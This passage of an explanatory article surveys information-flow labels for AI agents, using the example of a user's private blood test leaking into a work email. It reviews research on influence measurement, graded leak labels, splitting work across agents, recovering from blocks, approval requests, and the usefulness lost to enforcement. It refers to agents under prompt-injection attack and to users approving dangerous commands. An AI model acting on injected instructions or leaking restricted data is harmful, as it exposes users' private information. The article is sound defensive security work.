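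With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, while the best alternative for each model removed 22% to 38%. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, whereas asking a large model to judge a single input took about 13 seconds and cost four cents. An open model could do the measuring for a closed one with similar accuracy. In a test on 120 steps of an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the label creep and missed 3.9% of the true influences. A rule against acting on untrusted data blocked all 34 steps that carried out an attack.

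A 1% miss rate replaces the guarantee with a probability. If forty outputs drew on the blood test and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one lost its label would be about 33%. An output that lost its label would leak only if it went to someone who shouldn't have it. Sightline's training data also counted only influences that judges could see in the text, so it may miss subtler ones. A product could avoid both problems by using Sightline to choose which documents to drop and then having the model rewrite the reply without them.

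### Labels that record how much gets out

Neither method helps with the leave request, which does depend on the blood test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that record how much an output reveals about each source. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits. If a secret can influence an output only by selecting one of k possible texts, the output reveals at most

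log₂ k bits.

Suppose the leave email follows a template, and the blood test affects only whether it asks for a morning or a whole day. Then k is 2, and the email reveals at most one bit. Identifying one diagnosis among a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits, so a product might allow a few bits to reach the manager over a year and block the rest. It would have to add up the bits over all the emails.

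Counting bits measures how much information gets out but not how sensitive it is, so a single released bit may be the one the user wants to hide. Free text is also hard to measure, because k, the number of possible outputs, is enormous for even a short email, and a tighter estimate would again depend on a fallible measure of influence. The paper proposes graded labels as a direction for research and doesn't test them. They seem most useful for forms and fixed choices, where software can count the possibilities.

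### Reading in separate contexts

If the agent in the example had opened each document in a separate model call, the blood test would have restricted only the call that read it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much dividing work this way limits the restrictions. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and divided the calls among 5 to 20 agents. An agent that received or passed on anything sensitive stayed restricted for the rest of the task. They measured the loss as the share of tool calls that either caused an agent to become restricted or came from an agent that already was.

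The loss was smaller with more agents, because each had its own context. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced it. With four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the loss by about 5 percentage points compared with direct contact between agents, because the coordinator picked up the labels of whatever it passed on.

But direct contact creates more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal layout for each task didn't eliminate the loss, because some steps need the output of a sensitive step. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs some way to remove labels. Their simulation contained no language model and no real tasks, so the trends are more informative than the percentages.

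### Recovering from a block

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps a blocked agent find a permitted route instead of giving up or retrying blindly. The system keeps the cautious rule for combining labels, so reading more data cannot unblock a recipient. When it blocks a call, it searches a fixed list of approved steps and shows the agent which of them would help.

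For the blocked summary, the agent might have these options:

- **Start a branch.** A temporary copy of the agent opens the restricted documents and does the work that needs them. If the agent discards the branch, its own label stays as it was.
- **Transform the text.** A trusted program removes the restricted details, and the result gets a looser label that the operator has approved in advance.
- **Ask for permission.** The user, or another authority that the operator has named, approves this exact message to this exact recipient. The approval doesn't change the label, so the next message needs a new one.

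A branch starts with its parent's label, because otherwise an agent could drop a restriction just by starting a branch. Like the quarantined model in FIDES, a branch can return an answer in a predetermined form, such as a yes or no. The answer still carries the branch's restrictions unless the operator's policy lifts them. In the example, the agent could open the payslip, project plan and blood test in branches, discard the branches, and write to the sister using the calendar.

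APPA also handles unlabelled data, which includes most files on a personal computer, by giving it a partial label that lists the sources whose restrictions are still unknown. Treating all such data as secret would block nearly everything, and treating it as public would be unsafe. With a partial label, the agent can keep working with the data. When it tries to send something, approved software has to work out the missing label, and if it can't, APPA blocks the message.

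Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 20 long office tasks they had devised. It completed 88% to 90% of attempts, and none of the attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies. Much of the drop in completed tasks usually attributed to labels may therefore come from stopping at the first block. However, the tasks were designed to need recovery, and the operator's policy already contained the right remedies, whereas a home user is unlikely to have written such a policy.

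### Asking the user

When no automatic route exists, the user has to decide. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts how often this happens. The authors note that many real agents already ask before every action with consequences, so labels can reduce these requests by showing which actions are safe. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and rules so that the planner can avoid blocks. The table gives results for the 97 AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini.

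| Agent | Approvals requested | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before each consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

An ordinary agent asked the user for approval about once every two tasks, and Prudentia about once every six. These counts cover only completed tasks and assume that the user always says yes.

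These figures are probably too low for a restriction like the one on the thyroid result. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to be sent if every recipient may read the data, or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. An email about leave that gives the diagnosis could be sent under the second condition. A product that enforced the user's restriction would have to require the first condition, so it would ask the user more often.

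Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals a user has to give, but not for private data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can mark the email as trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting a single approval lift the restriction on a private document, because whether a disclosure is proper depends on the situation. This is sensible, since a user who lets a sister see the blood test hasn't agreed to show it to the manager, but it means the user has to be asked about each disclosure separately.

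Approval requests protect the user only if the user reads them, and most of Claude Code's testers approved a dangerous command. People do heed some browser warnings, however. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study, *Alice in Warningland*, found that people clicked through about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A warning's design and frequency probably affect whether people heed it.

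Labels could make permission requests more informative as well as less frequent. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the user no reason to refuse, while "This email to your manager uses your blood test. Send it?" reminds them of a restriction they may have forgotten. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing where the data came from but leave the design of such requests to later work. Over-labelling would make even well-written requests less effective, because a user who has been warned about the blood test for ten harmless emails may not read the eleventh warning.

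### The cost in completed tasks

Published figures for how much usefulness systems lose by enforcing labels differ widely. The table compares systems that were tested against a version without label enforcement, or a close substitute for one.

| System | Test | Completed without labels | Completed with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | AgentDojo, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| FlowSeal | Ordinary requests | 75.9% | 72.4% |
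| APPA | Long office tasks | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% |

The tests and models differ, so the rows don't rank the systems. The first figure in FlowSeal's row is for the best rival defence, which relied on instructions to the model. The systems also respond differently to a block, which could explain much of the gap. SPA ends the request if the label check rejects its plan, which happened to about 53% of plans. Girrens and Wang chose not to let the planner revise a rejected plan so that an attacker couldn't use repeated rejections to steer it. Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to tell a blocked agent how to request permission, and its checking model can clear harmless messages.

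A better design can also let an agent complete more tasks under equally strict rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an agent called ELBA. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets a helper model use tools and restricts it only after it reads untrusted data. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but only about 15% more with policies off. Stronger models also lose less performance, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with CaMeL.

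Most of these losses come from labels that track trust. These tests can't show whether a user who restricts one blood result would notice almost no difference or would find that an assistant with access to every file can hardly send anything.

### A guarantee or a system that people leave on

Some designers accept the lost usefulness. Girrens and Wang regard it as inherent in strict enforcement of trust labels. The case for accepting it is at least as good for secrets, since a blocked user can still write the email by hand. Also, a 1% miss rate is an average over ordinary cases, and an attacker will look for the cases that are missed.

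The opposing argument is that people will switch off a system that blocks too much, and a system that is off protects nothing. Let u be the share of users who keep it on and m the share of leaks that it misses. Then the share of leaks that get through is roughly

(1 − u) + u × m.

If a system catches every leak when it is on but only 60% of users keep it on, 40% of leaks get through, compared with about 6% for a system that misses 1% of leaks but is kept on by 95% of users. These figures are invented, and the miss rate (m) would be higher under attack, but they illustrate why the argument depends on how many users keep the system on (u). Benchmarks can't measure this because simulated users don't get annoyed and turn the system off.

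The two sides disagree less than they seem to when a message doesn't need the restricted data. The software can have the message rewritten from permitted documents, or read the restricted data in a separate branch, and keep both the guarantee and most of the usefulness. Messages that do need the data are harder, such as a request for a cooler desk while the thyroid treatment takes effect. No label can determine whether the user would accept the hint this gives about the treatment, so the software must either ask the user or trust a model to guess.

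A trial on months of ordinary personal use could settle much of this. For the first month, the software would attach labels and record which messages it would have blocked, without blocking any. Volunteers would review a sample of those messages and say which they would have wanted blocked. The researchers would then randomly assign people to strict labels, influence-based labels or strict labels with branches, and turn enforcement on. They would measure blocks and approval requests per 100 messages, the delay for each message, and how many people had switched the system off after three months. They would also ask people to review a sample of their approvals a week later, since people may approve requests quickly without thinking them through.

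The first month alone would be useful. If strict labels would have stopped two of every 100 messages, and users agreed with one of those stops, developers could use the simplest rule and ask about the rest. If the labels would have stopped 30 of every 100, and users agreed with only one, hardly anyone would leave the labels on.
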